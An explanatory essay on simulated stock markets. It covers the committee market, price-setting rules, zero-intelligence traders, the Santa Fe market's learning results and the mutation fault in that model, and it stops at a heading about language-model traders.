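Marwala and colleagues plotted each player's net worth over time and found that the richest player changed. They write that players with successful strategies "do not necessarily dominate indefinitely", because a strategy that works in one period may fail in another. They draw two different claims from this: in the abstract, that no player has a monopolistic advantage, and in the conclusion, that no player has one "on the prediction of the stock market".

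No player can have market power here, because the prices come from the historical record. Even a player that owned every share could not raise the price by holding them back. The simulation therefore could not have detected a monopoly in the economic sense.

The design makes it hard, though not impossible, for any player to keep an advantage in prediction. All the players learn from the same 50 days of prices, so none has private information. The genetic algorithm then spreads the better architectures from one player to another. Players built this way would probably forecast about equally well whatever real markets are like.

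The paper does not report the players' forecasting errors, which are needed to test the claim about prediction. Net worth is a poor substitute because in the committee market it depends on more than forecasting, including the order of play. Setati (2005), in *Machine Learning for Decision-Support in Distributed Networks*, a master's dissertation that Marwala supervised, tested whether the most profitable trader also forecasts best. A genetic algorithm bred 500 simulated traders over 100 generations. In each generation, they traded the shares of South African Breweries for 56 days, following technical indicators, which are formulas based on past prices. Setati trained a neural network on the winner's indicators and compared it with networks trained on those of 50 randomly chosen traders. The winner's indicators did not necessarily give the best forecasts, and in one run those of an unsuccessful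 trader from the tenth generation did better. Setati warns that a longer trading period might change the result.

Setati's networks also produced forecasts that looked accurate on a graph but repeated the price from about four days earlier. Adding the last four prices as inputs only reduced the lag to one day. Hurwitz and Marwala (2012), in *Common Mistakes when Applying Computational Intelligence and Machine Learning to Stock Market modelling*, call this time-series tracking. Because prices usually change little from one day to the next, a network can achieve a small average error by repeating the latest price, but such a forecast is useless for trading. In the opening chapter of *Economic Modeling Using Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2013), the book that includes the committee-market chapter, Marwala repeats the warning and recommends forecasting the change in price instead.

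The networks in the committee market forecast the price itself from past prices of the same index, which is the setup the warning describes. If they had this problem, the price changes they predicted would have been close to zero and often wrong in sign, and the lead in net worth would have passed from player to player largely by chance. It is impossible to tell whether this happened without knowing the forecasting errors.

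Neither the paper nor Marwala's chapter reports repeated runs with new random numbers, a measure of how concentrated wealth became or a statistical test. The chapter repeats the paper's claim about prediction. It also keeps the sentence beginning "This figure indicates" but omits the graph of net worth that the sentence refers to.

A single run would rarely be enough to show that one player forecasts better than the others. With five equally good players, the one that gains most in one 50-day period will also gain most in the next about one time in five. A run of ten periods allows nine such comparisons, so about two repeats would be normal. If the best forecaster's real chance of repeating were 30% rather than 20%, detecting the difference reliably would take well over a hundred comparisons.

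*Quenching Speculation in Quantum Markets via Entangled Neural Traders* (2026) describes a later market with some of the features the committee market lacked. Eight neural-network traders each start with 10 units of cash and 10 of stock, and the market price is the average price at which they trade with one another. The simulation runs many times, with new random weights each time, to show how much the price path varies by chance. Because the traders' orders determine the price, one of them could in principle profit by moving it.

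## How is the price set, and how much does the rule matter?

Players in the committee market traded at announced prices, but a market whose price responds to orders needs a rule for turning those orders into a price. Modellers often use one of four rules, and a small example shows how much the choice can matter.

Five traders value a share at 96, 98, 101, 103 and 107. Each period, every trader buys one share if the price is below their own valuation, sells one if it is above, and does nothing if it is equal. All five have enough cash and shares to continue indefinitely, and the price starts at 100. The traders do not forecast or learn, and their valuations never change.

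### Trading at an announced price

Under the first rule, the program sets a price and does not change it in response to orders. If three traders want to buy at 100 and two want to sell, two trades take place and the price stays at 100. One buyer goes without, which economists call rationing.

The loss depends on which buyer fails to trade. Each trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's. If the buyer with a value of 101 fails to trade, the two trades create a total gain of 16, the most this market can produce. If the buyer with a value of 107 fails to trade, the total gain is 10. Allocative efficiency is the actual gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain, so it is 100% in the first case and 62.5% in the second.

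The rule assumes that unfilled orders put no pressure on the price. This is roughly what happens when a company sells new shares to the public at a fixed price. If investors apply for more shares than the company is selling, some receive fewer than they asked for.

### Adjustment by excess demand

The second rule is the one that Ross and colleagues use. With N traders and a price impact of d, it is

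p(t+1) = p(t) + d × (buys − sells)/N.

With d = 5, the one surplus buyer raises the price from 100 to 101. The trader with a value of 101 then drops out, leaving two buyers and two sellers, so the price stays at 101. With d = 10, the price rises from 100 to 102, where three traders want to sell and only two want to buy. It then falls back to 100 and keeps alternating between the two prices without ever settling.

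With d = 20, the price goes to 104, then 92, then 112, and then keeps alternating between 92 and 112. All five traders want to buy at 92 and all five want to sell at 112, so they can never trade with one another.

Even d = 5 works only because its step of 1 lands exactly on 101. With d = 4, the price ends up alternating between 100.8 and 101.6. In a large market, demand usually changes more smoothly. Suppose each rise of 1 in the price lowers excess demand per trader by b when the price is near the level at which purchases equal sales. If the price is x too high in one period, it will be (1 − db)x too high in the next. The error shrinks steadily if db is below 1. If db is between 1 and 2, the price overshoots but the swings shrink, and if db is above 2, they grow.

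The swings between 92 and 112 come entirely from the rule, though someone who saw only the prices might take them for waves of optimism and panic. Learning traders would make the rule's effect harder to detect. They could discover that buying at 92 and selling at 112 is profitable, but they would then have learned a feature of the program. A researcher can check for this effect by keeping the traders the same and changing the rule. Chiaromonte and Dosi (1999), in *Modeling a Decentralized Asset Market*, designed a simulation with separate modules for traders and trading rules, partly to allow such comparisons.

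Under the adjustment rule, someone must also fill the unmatched orders, as market makers do in real markets. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, for example, had to use their own capital to reduce imbalances between buying and selling (Niu and Parsons, 2009, *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*). A market maker that filled the surplus orders in the example with d = 10 would sell a share at 100, buy one back at 102 and lose 2 in every cycle. A real firm would soon change its quotes. In Kyle's 1985 model, the market maker sets its price by inferring the share's value from the orders.

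### A market-clearing price

The third rule is to find the price at which purchases equal sales and carry out all trades at that price. In the example this is 101, because just below it there are three buyers and two sellers, and just above it two buyers and three sellers. The traders with values of 96 and 98 sell to those with values of 103 and 107, for the full gain of 16.

To find this price, the program needs to know what each trader would do at every possible price. Suppose that trader j has cash cⱼ and sⱼ shares, and wants to keep a fraction iⱼ of its wealth in shares. The total number of shares is fixed, so the market clears at

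p = Σ iⱼcⱼ / Σ (1 − iⱼ)sⱼ.

If two traders each have 100 in cash and one share, and both want half their wealth in shares, the price is 100. If one raises its fraction to 60%, the price rises to 122. If both wanted only cash, the price would be zero, and if both wanted only shares, it would have no upper limit. *On the Nature of the Stock Market* (Blok, 2000) avoids these extremes by making every trader keep at least a small part of its wealth in cash and a small part in shares.

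Blok's traders deal only with one market maker, which sets one clearing price a day. Blok compares this to how exchanges process orders that build up before the opening, and to trading in some rarely traded shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The rule assumes that traders can wait, and it leaves out whatever would have happened between clearings.

### Tâtonnement and consensus trading

The economist Léon Walras described a way to find a market's clearing price, which he called tâtonnement (French for "groping"). An auctioneer calls out a price, and the traders state how much they would buy or sell at that price. The auctioneer raises the price if they want to buy more than they want to sell, lowers it if they want to sell more, and calls again. Nobody trades until the two amounts are equal. In the example with d = 5, the auctioneer calls 100, then 101, and two trades follow. With d = 10,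 the auctioneer alternates between 100 and 102 forever, and nobody trades.

*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) explains that tâtonnement rules out trades before the market reaches equilibrium because economists feared that trades at the wrong price could change that equilibrium.

In consensus trading, the committee market's procedure, the price instead stays fixed while shares change hands. At an announced price of 100, trading ends after two trades because no sellers are left, although one buyer still wants a share. Players can therefore reach consensus at a price that does not clear the market. Compared with trading at the clearing price, the two sellers receive 1 less per share and the two successful buyers pay 1 less.

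Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, calls tâtonnement a fiction that rarely occurs in practice, and cites Leonid Hurwicz's finding that traders may have good reason to misstate how much they want to buy or sell.

### The continuous double auction

The fourth rule is the continuous double auction, in which a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an offer. Cliff (2021), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, notes that most major financial markets work this way. Nobody has to find a clearing price or fill surplus orders, but the modeller must decide when each trader acts and what price each order carries.

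Suppose the five traders arrive one at a time and each trades at most once. An arriving trader accepts the best order in the book if it would gain by doing so. Otherwise, it posts a bid 1 below its value and an offer 1 above it. Trades take place at the price of the order already in the book.

| Order of arrival (by value) | Trade prices | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 107, 98, 103, 101 | 97 and 99 | 16 |
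| 107, 96, 103, 98, 101 | 106 and 102 | 16 |
| 101, 107, 96, 98, 103 | 102 and 97 | 8 |

In the first two sequences, the same traders sell to the same buyers, but the buyers get most of the gain in the first and the sellers get most of it in the second. In the third, the trader with a value of 98 buys a share that the trader with a value of 103 would have paid more for. None of the six trades takes place at 101.

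Many simulations randomize the order in which traders act. *PAMS* (Hirano, Takata and Izumi, 2023) presents a platform that can run neural-network traders in a continuous double auction. By default, the platform picks one trader at random at each step and lets it place orders. Some of the price movement in such a market therefore comes from the order in which traders act.

The size of the order book matters too. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes a 1993 study in which Bollerslev and Domowitz kept the traders random and varied the size of the book from 1 to 6. With a larger book, which held orders that a smaller one would have discarded, prices were less volatile, the gap between the best bid and the best offer was narrower, and orders found a match sooner.

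### Traders who bid at random

In Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment with "zero intelligence" traders, six buyers and six sellers traded a good in a double auction. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. The simplest traders were programs that picked a price at random between 1 and 200, even at a loss. A second type of program also picked at random, but never bid above its value or asked less than its cost. Business students traded under the same rules.

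Niu and Parsons reproduce the average efficiency in five markets with different supply and demand:

| Market | Random traders | Random traders that avoid losses | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Second | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Third | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Fourth | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Fifth | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The random traders that avoided losses did better than the students in three of the five markets. Sunder writes that he and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain the result.

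This happens because buyers with high values can bid high and sellers with low costs can ask low prices, so both tend to trade early and leave. In an example from Brewer and colleagues, the highest buyer's value is 140 and the lowest seller's cost is 30, so the first trade can take place at any price between the two. If the most eager pairs trade first, the sixth and last pair has a value of 65 and a cost of 55, so its price must be close to the equilibrium of 55 to 60. Random traders follow this order only roughly, but closely enough to realise most of the gains from trade.

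*What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) examines which market rules produce efficiency. In Sunder's example, a buyer values a unit at 1, a seller's cost is 0, and both choose prices at random between 0 and 1. The bid exceeds the offer half the time, so a single round of bidding achieves 50% of the possible gain on average. Further rounds give the traders more chances to agree.

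Now add a large crowd of buyers who value the unit at only β, and let the highest bid win. The crowd's best bid will be very close to β. The first buyer beats it with probability 1 − β, for a gain of 1. Otherwise someone in the crowd wins, for a gain of β. Expected efficiency is therefore

(1 − β) + β²,

which is lowest when β is a half, at 75%. Rivals with low values rarely win, and when rivals with high values win, little is lost. Letting sellers post prices as well raises the minimum to 81%, provided that the exchange collects the orders before matching the best ones. Matching orders as they arrive is less efficient but finds a price faster.

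Unlike shares, the units in these experiments could not be resold. The results show how well an auction allocates goods whose value each trader already knows, but not whether it would price a share correctly when its value depends on what others will pay later.

### Objections and replies

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, accepted that the auction's rules matter but disputed the claim about prices. They showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Suppose that every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers, so the equilibrium price is 50. No seller asks for less than 50, and random offers are usually higher, so the average price must be above equilibrium. The price also settled above the predicted level among human traders in one of Vernon Smith's experiments,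 published in 1962, in which every seller also had the same cost.

Cliff and Bruten's own "zero intelligence plus" traders raise or lower their profit margins according to which orders succeed. These traders' prices came much closer to those of human traders. According to Niu and Parsons, their individual profits were also closer to what each would have earned at the equilibrium price, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Allocative efficiency doesn't capture this because it measures only the total gain, regardless of who receives it.

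Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that random traders' prices do not converge at all. The standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for simulated traders that use past orders to estimate how likely an offer is to succeed. Much of the disagreement is about what "convergence" means. Gode and Sunder meant that the last trades of a period come close to equilibrium, while their critics expect prices to stay there in later periods. Random traders remember nothing, so their offers are as far apart at the start of each period as they were at the start of the last.

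Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the ban on losses as a budget limit that the market imposes. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but it can't stop them from paying more than the good is worth to them, because that value is private. Avoiding losses is therefore part of how the traders behave. On this view, the rise from 48.8% to 98.2% in the fourth market comes from a little good sense among the traders, since the auction rules were the same in both cases.

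This objection is right, but traders' refusal to trade at a loss is not enough to secure all the possible gains. In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro (2009) gives an example with buyers' values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers' costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but the total gain is 5 out of a possible 15. The auction also has to give priority to high bids and low offers.

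Sunder now lists the judgement to avoid losses among his assumptions, but he maintains that this requirement is so weak that it hardly differs from having to pay for what one buys. This gives up part of the original claim. The more surprising part still holds, which is that traders can realise nearly all the gains from trade without trying to maximise their profits.

Sunder also argues that random traders are a good model of early trading, before a market has settled. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) is part of the evidence for this. It studies price ceilings above the equilibrium and price floors below it, which have an effect in laboratory markets although in theory they should not. Ladley reports that random traders reproduced five of the seven effects seen with people.

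Brewer and colleagues tested a market in which the most eager traders do not leave. Whenever someone used a private value or cost, the program immediately passed it to another participant, so supply and demand never shrank. Prices still converged when people traded, but not when random traders did. Share trading probably resembles this design more than the original one, because investors who have just traded can return and new ones keep arriving.

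Traders who pursue profit can also make an auction less efficient. The winner of a 1990 tournament between 30 trading programs waited while others bargained, then stepped in when the best bid and offer were close together. Niu and Parsons report that in later simulations, where successful strategies spread, efficiency fell once most traders used the winner's strategy. Random traders are also easy to exploit. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started from markets in which no trader could gain by switching to another of a small set of random strategies. They still found more profitable strategies using reinforcement learning.

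## Do prices settle at the fundamental value?

Unlike the buyers and sellers in Gode and Sunder's auctions, share traders have to estimate what a share is worth. The best-known test of whether learning leads them to price shares at their fundamental value is the Santa Fe market, which researchers at the Santa Fe Institute ran in various versions from 1989. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) found that it depends on how often traders revise their forecasting rules. Later work has cast doubt on part of this result.

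### One share and a safe asset

In this market, 25 traders divide their money between a share and a safe asset that pays a fixed rate of interest r. There are 25 shares in total. The dividend follows the formula

d(t) = d̄ + ρ(d(t−1) − d̄) + ε(t),

where d̄ is the average dividend, ε a random shock and ρ = 0.95. A dividend that is 1 above average will therefore be about 0.95 above average in the next period. The traders do not know this formula.

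Each period, every trader forecasts the next price plus the next dividend, E, and works out how many shares it wants at a price of p:

x = (E − (1 + r)p)/(λσ²).

The top line is the gain the trader expects from a share compared with putting the same money in the safe asset. In the bottom line, λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of its forecasting errors. Suppose r = 10%, λ = 0.5 and σ² = 4. At a price of 80, a trader that forecasts 90 expects to gain 90 − 88 = 2 and wants one share. A trader that forecasts 92 wants two.

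The program then sets the market-clearing price. If the traders all have the same σ², this is

p = (average E − λσ²)/(1 + r).

With two traders and two shares, forecasts of 90 and 94 give a price of (92 − 2)/1.1, or about 81.8. The trader who forecasts 94 holds both shares and the other holds none.

At the rational-expectations benchmark, all traders make the same correct forecast and hold one share each. If the average dividend is 10, the fundamental value averages 10/0.1 = 100, but the benchmark price averages only (10 − 2)/0.1 = 80 because traders want to be paid for bearing risk. Even perfect forecasters would not bring the price to the fundamental value in this market, so the fair test is whether it settles at the benchmark. When the dividend changes by 1, the benchmark price changes by ρ/(1 + r − ρ), or about 6.3 with these numbers. This is less than the 10 that a permanent change would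 cause, because the dividend drifts back to its average.

### A hundred rules per trader

No trader can know what the others expect, so the traders in Arthur and colleagues' model learn to forecast by trial and error. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, each made up of a condition and a forecast. The conditions refer to 12 true-or-false statements about the market. Six compare the price with the current dividend divided by the interest rate, a rough measure of value. Four compare the price with its own average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods, which helps a trader detect trends. The last two are controls that carry no information, since one is always true and the other always false. A rule may require each statement to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it.

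The forecast has the form a(p + d) + b. In an invented example, a trader might forecast 0.98(p + d) + 3 if the price is above its five-period average but not above 112.5% of the value measure. At a price of 80 and a dividend of 10, the forecast is 91.2, and the trader wants 1.6 shares instead of one. Using past prices this way is called technical trading, and rules that include any of the four trend conditions are technical rules.

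The traders learn at two speeds. After each period, the program updates the accuracy of the rules that applied, and a trader relies on its most accurate ones. Less often, the genetic algorithm replaces each trader's weakest rules with mixed and mutated copies of the better ones. Rules with many conditions are slightly less likely to be copied, so useless conditions should gradually disappear. Arthur and colleagues chose rules over neural networks because rules make it easier to see which information the traders use.

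Conditions serve no purpose at the benchmark, because a single rule gives the right forecast in every state of the market. With the numbers above, that rule is 0.95(p + d) + 4.5.

### Slow and fast revision

Arthur and colleagues first made two checks. They fixed every rule at the benchmark forecast, and the program reproduced the benchmark price. Then they showed the traders a given series of benchmark prices, and the traders learned approximately the right values of a and b.

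In the main experiments, prices reacted and the rules started out scattered around the benchmark. There were two sets of 25 runs, and each run lasted 250,000 periods. The genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average in one set and every 250 in the other. The sets also differed in two other learning settings, but the researchers report essentially the same results when only the interval changes.

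When traders revised their rules slowly, the price soon reached the benchmark and stayed near it. A trader with an unusual forecast did poorly because most other forecasts, and therefore the price, were close to the benchmark. Technical conditions gradually disappeared from the rules. When traders revised their rules faster, these conditions spread for about 150,000 periods and then persisted, with no sign of decline in informal runs of a million periods.

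| Median of 25 runs | Revision every 1,000 periods | Revision every 250 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.1002 | 2.1007 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.0131 | 0.3429 |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |

The clearest difference was in trading volume, which was about three times as high with faster revision. The standard deviation of returns was almost the same. The tails were slightly fatter, as measured by excess kurtosis (zero for a bell curve), but the daily returns of real shares usually have a far higher kurtosis.

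Arthur and colleagues also report temporary bubbles and crashes in the faster market, but these were so small that the researchers doubled the gap between the price and the benchmark on their graph to make it easier to see. *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, a 2022 philosophy paper that compares models of this kind, also describes the Santa Fe price as following the fundamental value very closely, with volatility clustering in the gap between them. Even the faster market therefore stays close to value, and it resembles real markets mostly in the pattern of its deviations. Volatility and volume both persisted from one period to the next and rose together, as they do in the daily record of IBM shares. *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999) checked the simulated prices for a longer list of known features of real markets and found several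 of them.

The faster market also kept changing. In some early experiments, the researchers saved successful traders with their rules and put them back into the market much later. These traders then did worse than average, because the other traders had changed their rules in the meantime.

Trend rules can last even in a market where one simple rule is enough, because traders who share them can make them look accurate. If many traders have come to expect further rises after a rise, they buy when the price goes up, and their buying pushes it up again. When traders revise their rules slowly, enough similar rules are unlikely to appear together for this to happen.

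### A fault in the mutation step

The main evidence that fast learners had become technical traders was that technical conditions spread through their rules. *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (Ehrentreich, 2002) traced this spread to a fault in the program, in which mutation tended to add conditions to the rules whether or not they improved the forecast.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that mutation replaces an entry in a rule with "yes", "no" or "ignore", each with a probability of one third. Two of the three outcomes make the rule use the condition, so with mutation alone, rules that began with only a few conditions would end up using about two thirds of those available. Selection works against this, but when rules are revised often, each one is tested for less time before the next round of mutation. Selection then probably removes fewer useless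 conditions, and technical trading appears to increase with the speed of learning.

Comparing technical conditions with the two control conditions could have exposed the problem, because a faulty mutation step would add control conditions too. Arthur and colleagues proposed counting technical trading as real only if technical conditions became more common than the controls. But their graph of its rise compares how common technical conditions were at the two speeds, and the fault could produce the same graph.

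Ehrentreich (2004), in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, changed the mutation step and ran the market again. The traders always learned to ignore the conditions, which is correct at the benchmark. But the simulated prices still showed a shift, so Ehrentreich claims only partial support for the hypothesis that traders of this kind will find the benchmark. The correction removes the best evidence for technical trading but leaves some evidence that prices depart from the benchmark.

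Ehrentreich's later book on the model, *Agent-Based Modeling*, uses results from population genetics to explain how technical trading could exist even in an efficient market. When selection is weak, less fit rules can survive. A condition that makes almost no difference to the forecast may spread just because the program happened to copy the rules that contain it. Counting technical rules is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are useful.

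### Do technical rules pay?

A more direct test is to compare the wealth of traders who have technical rules with that of traders who don't. Joshi, Parker and Bedau did this with the original program in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*. They placed one trader among 25 others and allowed or banned technical rules separately for the single trader and for the rest. The genetic algorithm replaced the weakest 12% of each trader's rules every 100 periods. They ran each combination 45 times for 300,000 periods, using the same 45 dividend sequences for every combination. The table gives the single trader's average final wealth, in units of 10,000.

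| | All others may use technical rules | No others may use them |
|---|---|---|
| Trader may use technical rules | 113 | 154 |
| Trader may not | 97 | 137 |

A trader ends up richer with technical rules than without them, whatever the others do. But when all traders have them, each ends up with wealth of 113, compared with 137 when none do. Joshi and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each trader's best choice leaves them all worse off than if none had made it. When all traders have the rules, prices are also about twice as variable, and their correlation with fundamental value is only about a third as high.

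The researchers argue that trend-following makes prices noisier, so everyone forecasts less accurately and earns less. This can't fully account for the drop from 137 to 113. The number of shares is fixed, the dividends are the same in both cases, and one trader's gain from a trade is another's loss, so bad forecasts redistribute wealth without reducing the total. The difference may come from the program's bookkeeping. In a related paper, the same researchers mention an "opportunity cost" of 10%, and if the program charges it on the value of shares, the total would depend on the average share price. This objection does not affect the advantage of having technical rules when others do or don't, because that advantage concerns how wealth is divided.

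The experiment also bears on the dispute about mutation. In a typical run in which all traders could use technical rules, 80% of the conditions in use were technical. Six of the 14 conditions available in this version of the market were technical, so a mutation step that added all conditions equally would have led to a share of about 43%. The fault may have raised the total number of conditions in use, but it doesn't explain why technical ones were so much more common than the rest.

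Joshi, Parker and Bedau (2002), in *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria*, studied the speed of learning by letting a single trader revise its rules at a different rate from everyone else. The trader did best by matching the others only when they revised every 100 periods. If they revised more often than that, it did best by revising less often than they did, which let it exploit longer patterns. If they revised less often than every 100 periods, it gained by revising more often than they did and exploiting shorter patterns.

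The market therefore has an equilibrium at a revision speed where prices are volatile and technical trading is common. If traders all revised every 1,000 periods or more, prices would be steadier, but each trader would then have a reason to revise more often. Joshi and colleagues fixed the speeds in advance, so their simulations do not show that traders would find this equilibrium on their own. They also did not determine why it lies at 100 periods. They report that all traders earn less there, though the same bookkeeping question applies to this comparison of total wealth.

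### Where the stylised facts come from

Disagreement among the traders explains the heavy trading in the Santa Fe market. Volatility clustering is harder to explain, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms.

Arthur and colleagues suggest that discoveries set off chain reactions. When one trader finds a better rule and trades on it, the price changes. This makes other traders' rules more or less accurate, so they switch rules too. To test this, the researchers made traders update their accuracy estimates more quickly, which should cause more switching. Volatility became more persistent, as they had predicted.

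In a model by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, traders switch between two strategies. Fundamentalists trade on the difference between the price and the fundamental value, and chartists follow trends. *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* explains that changes in the fundamental value follow a bell curve, but the returns have fat tails and clustered volatility. Bursts of volatility occur when the proportion of chartists exceeds a critical value. This happens for a wide range of settings, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular choice of them.

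Short memory is another possible cause. Blake LeBaron, who helped to build the Santa Fe market, later studied markets in which some traders learn from long records and others only from recent events. Suppose that each trader updates its estimate of risk by the rule

new σ² = old σ² + g × (squared error − old σ²),

where a large g means a short memory. With g = 0.1, half the weight falls on roughly the last seven periods, and with g = 0.01 on roughly the last 69. Start from the earlier example, with σ² = 4 and a price of 80, and suppose that the traders' forecast is wrong by 6. A short-memory trader raises its σ² to 7.2, and a long-memory trader only to 4.32. If they expect the new level of risk to last, the price at which they are willing to hold one share each falls to 64 in a market of short-memory traders, and to 78.4 in a market of long-memory traders. The fall to 64 is itself a large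 surprise, which keeps the short-memory traders' estimates of risk high.

Short-memory traders can survive in competition with long-memory traders, even though long-memory traders have more data. Short-memory traders' own reactions can keep the market turbulent, and while it is turbulent, recent prices are a better guide to current risk than the long-run average. Markets with several memory lengths can produce fat tails, persistent volatility and long swings around the fundamental value, even though returns are hard to predict from one period to the next.

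Reinforcement learners have a similar setting, the learning rate. A high rate gives recent experience more weight, so traders change strategy quickly. *Mesoscale effects of trader learning behaviors in financial markets*, a 2024 simulation, varies this rate, the traders' tendency to follow the crowd and the number of noise traders. The resulting markets range from extremely volatile to fairly stable.

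But faster learning does not always give fatter tails. *The Power Law Characteristics of Stock Price Jump Intervals*, a 2018 simulation study, compares traders that never learn with traders that learn every day, every 20 days or every 30 days. Returns were close to a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3, both without learning (2.98) and with daily learning (3.25). All four conditions used the same random seed, so the comparison rests on a single sequence of chance events, but it is a reason not to assume that faster learning always makes a simulated market more realistic.

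The remaining fact to explain is that returns are nearly unpredictable. Modellers usually get this result by adding random noise to the price, but noise makes a pattern harder to detect without removing it. If the price tends to rise by 1 every Monday and the modeller adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, an observer could still detect the pattern after about 400 Mondays.

In *Removing systematic patterns in returns in a financial market model* (Witte, 2011), traders use a very simple neural network to find regularities in past prices, then trade on them. If they expect the price to rise on Monday, they buy beforehand, which raises the price early and leaves a smaller rise for Monday. In the simulations, this trading removed the patterns and made prices unpredictable.

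This seems to contradict the Santa Fe result, in which traders looking for patterns could create them. A trader that buys before a rise that would have happened anyway makes the price rise earlier, which weakens the pattern. If it buys because the price has just risen, its order adds to the trend. The same network could do either, depending on what it had learned.

### When prices converge

In *Agent-Based Models of Financial Markets*, Chan, LeBaron and colleagues (1999) tested both kinds of pattern trader in a market where most traders were trying to work out the value of a share. The share lasts one trading period and then pays a single dividend of 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely. In the basic version, 20 traders start every period with 10 units of cash and five shares, and trade in a double auction. The market runs for 75 periods so that traders can learn from experience, and the researchers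 repeated each experiment 100 times.

In the first experiment, every trader knows one dividend that the share will not pay. If the true dividend is 1, some know that it isn't 0 and others that it isn't 2. No trader knows the true dividend, but together they have enough information to work it out.

Each trader learns from the market by recording the average price of the last ten trades and the dividend that followed. Suppose a trader knows the dividend is not 2, and the recent average price is 0.8. If such an average occurred in 30% of its records from periods that paid 1, and in 10% of its records from periods that paid 0, the probability of a dividend of 1 is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The trader then values the share at 0.75.

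Prices were erratic in the early periods but later came close to the true dividend. They converged faster and more closely in a second experiment, in which half the traders knew the dividend and the other half knew nothing. The informed traders ended up richer, but their lead shrank as the others learned to infer the dividend from the price.

Prices did not converge when the share was worth different amounts to different traders and each trader had the usual 10 units of cash. One group received 0, 1 or 3 depending on the outcome, and the other received 2, 0 or 1. The benchmark price is the higher of the two payments, and the group that receives it should end up with all the shares. When each trader had 40 units, prices moved some way towards the benchmark, and nearly all the shares went to the traders who valued them most.

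Part of the reason is that the buyers could not afford the shares. When the benchmark price was 3, the ten traders in one group needed 150 units of cash to buy the other group's 50 shares, but they started with only 100. The traders also did not know that others might receive different payments, so they misread the price. In one of these experiments, two outcomes led to almost the same average prices, and the traders could not tell them apart.

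Human traders did better in one comparable experiment, which the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder reported in 1982. When some of the traders knew the outcome, prices converged even though the payments differed. Chan and colleagues attribute this to people's knowledge that payments could differ. In later experiments by Plott and Sunder, where the information was scattered among the traders, prices did not converge with human traders either.

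The researchers then added momentum traders, who expect the latest percentage change in price to repeat. After a rise from 1 to 1.1, for example, they forecast 1.21. Adding five of them to the 20 original traders brought prices closer to the true dividend, because the original traders had more orders to trade against. With 25 or more, prices were usually further from the dividend than with no momentum traders. But the original traders adapted, and by the last ten periods prices were about equally accurate with 0, 25 or 50 momentum traders.

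In the final experiment, five of the 20 traders each compared the last five prices with its own records, found the ten closest matches and averaged the dividends that had followed. From about the fifth period to the fortieth, these traders earned clearly more than the other 15, which means that prices contained patterns. Their lead then shrank, and prices still converged.

All the traders in this market except the momentum traders were forecasting the dividend. It was paid at the end of every period and trading could not change it, so they could correct their mistakes each period. Santa Fe traders forecast the next price plus the next dividend. In the earlier example, these are 80 and 10, so eight ninths of what they forecast depends on what they and the other traders do next, and a shared mistake can last much longer.

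## What happens when the traders are language models?

Unlike the Santa Fe traders, language models have been trained on text that explains dividends, interest rates and how to value a share. That text also contains a lot about investors who bought only because prices were rising. A language-model trader could therefore buy based on a share's estimated value or because its price is rising, and experiments since 2025 have found both behaviours.

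### A price made of forecasts

The simplest test reuses an experiment that the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues ran with people and published in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. Nobody trades. A program turns the forecasts straight into a price:

p = (average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and the interest rate is 5% per period. The fundamental value is therefore 3/0.05 = 60. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work this out, but they know neither the formula nor how many others are forecasting.

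If all six participants keep forecasting 100, the price is 98.1 and each forecast is wrong by only 1.9. Participants earn 1,300 points per period minus 1,300/49 times the squared error, and nothing if the error is above 7, so each would earn about 1,204. If one of the six instead forecasts 60, the fundamental value, the price drops to 91.7. That forecast is wrong by 31.7 and the other five are wrong by 8.3, so nobody earns anything. A participant who knows the fundamental value therefore gains nothing by forecasting it while the others forecast something else.

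Whether a rise turns into a bubble depends on how far the participants extend it. They have to forecast two periods beyond the last price they have seen. Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 80. If everyone adds the latest change once, the forecast is 90 and the price becomes 88.6. If they keep using this rule, the price climbs to about 103 and then falls. If everyone instead adds the change twice, the next three prices are 98.1, 130.7 and 189.6, and the sixth reaches 828. The experiment caps forecasts at 1,000, so the price can never exceed 955. Participants discover the cap only if they try to enter a higher forecast.

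### Fifteen models, three outcomes

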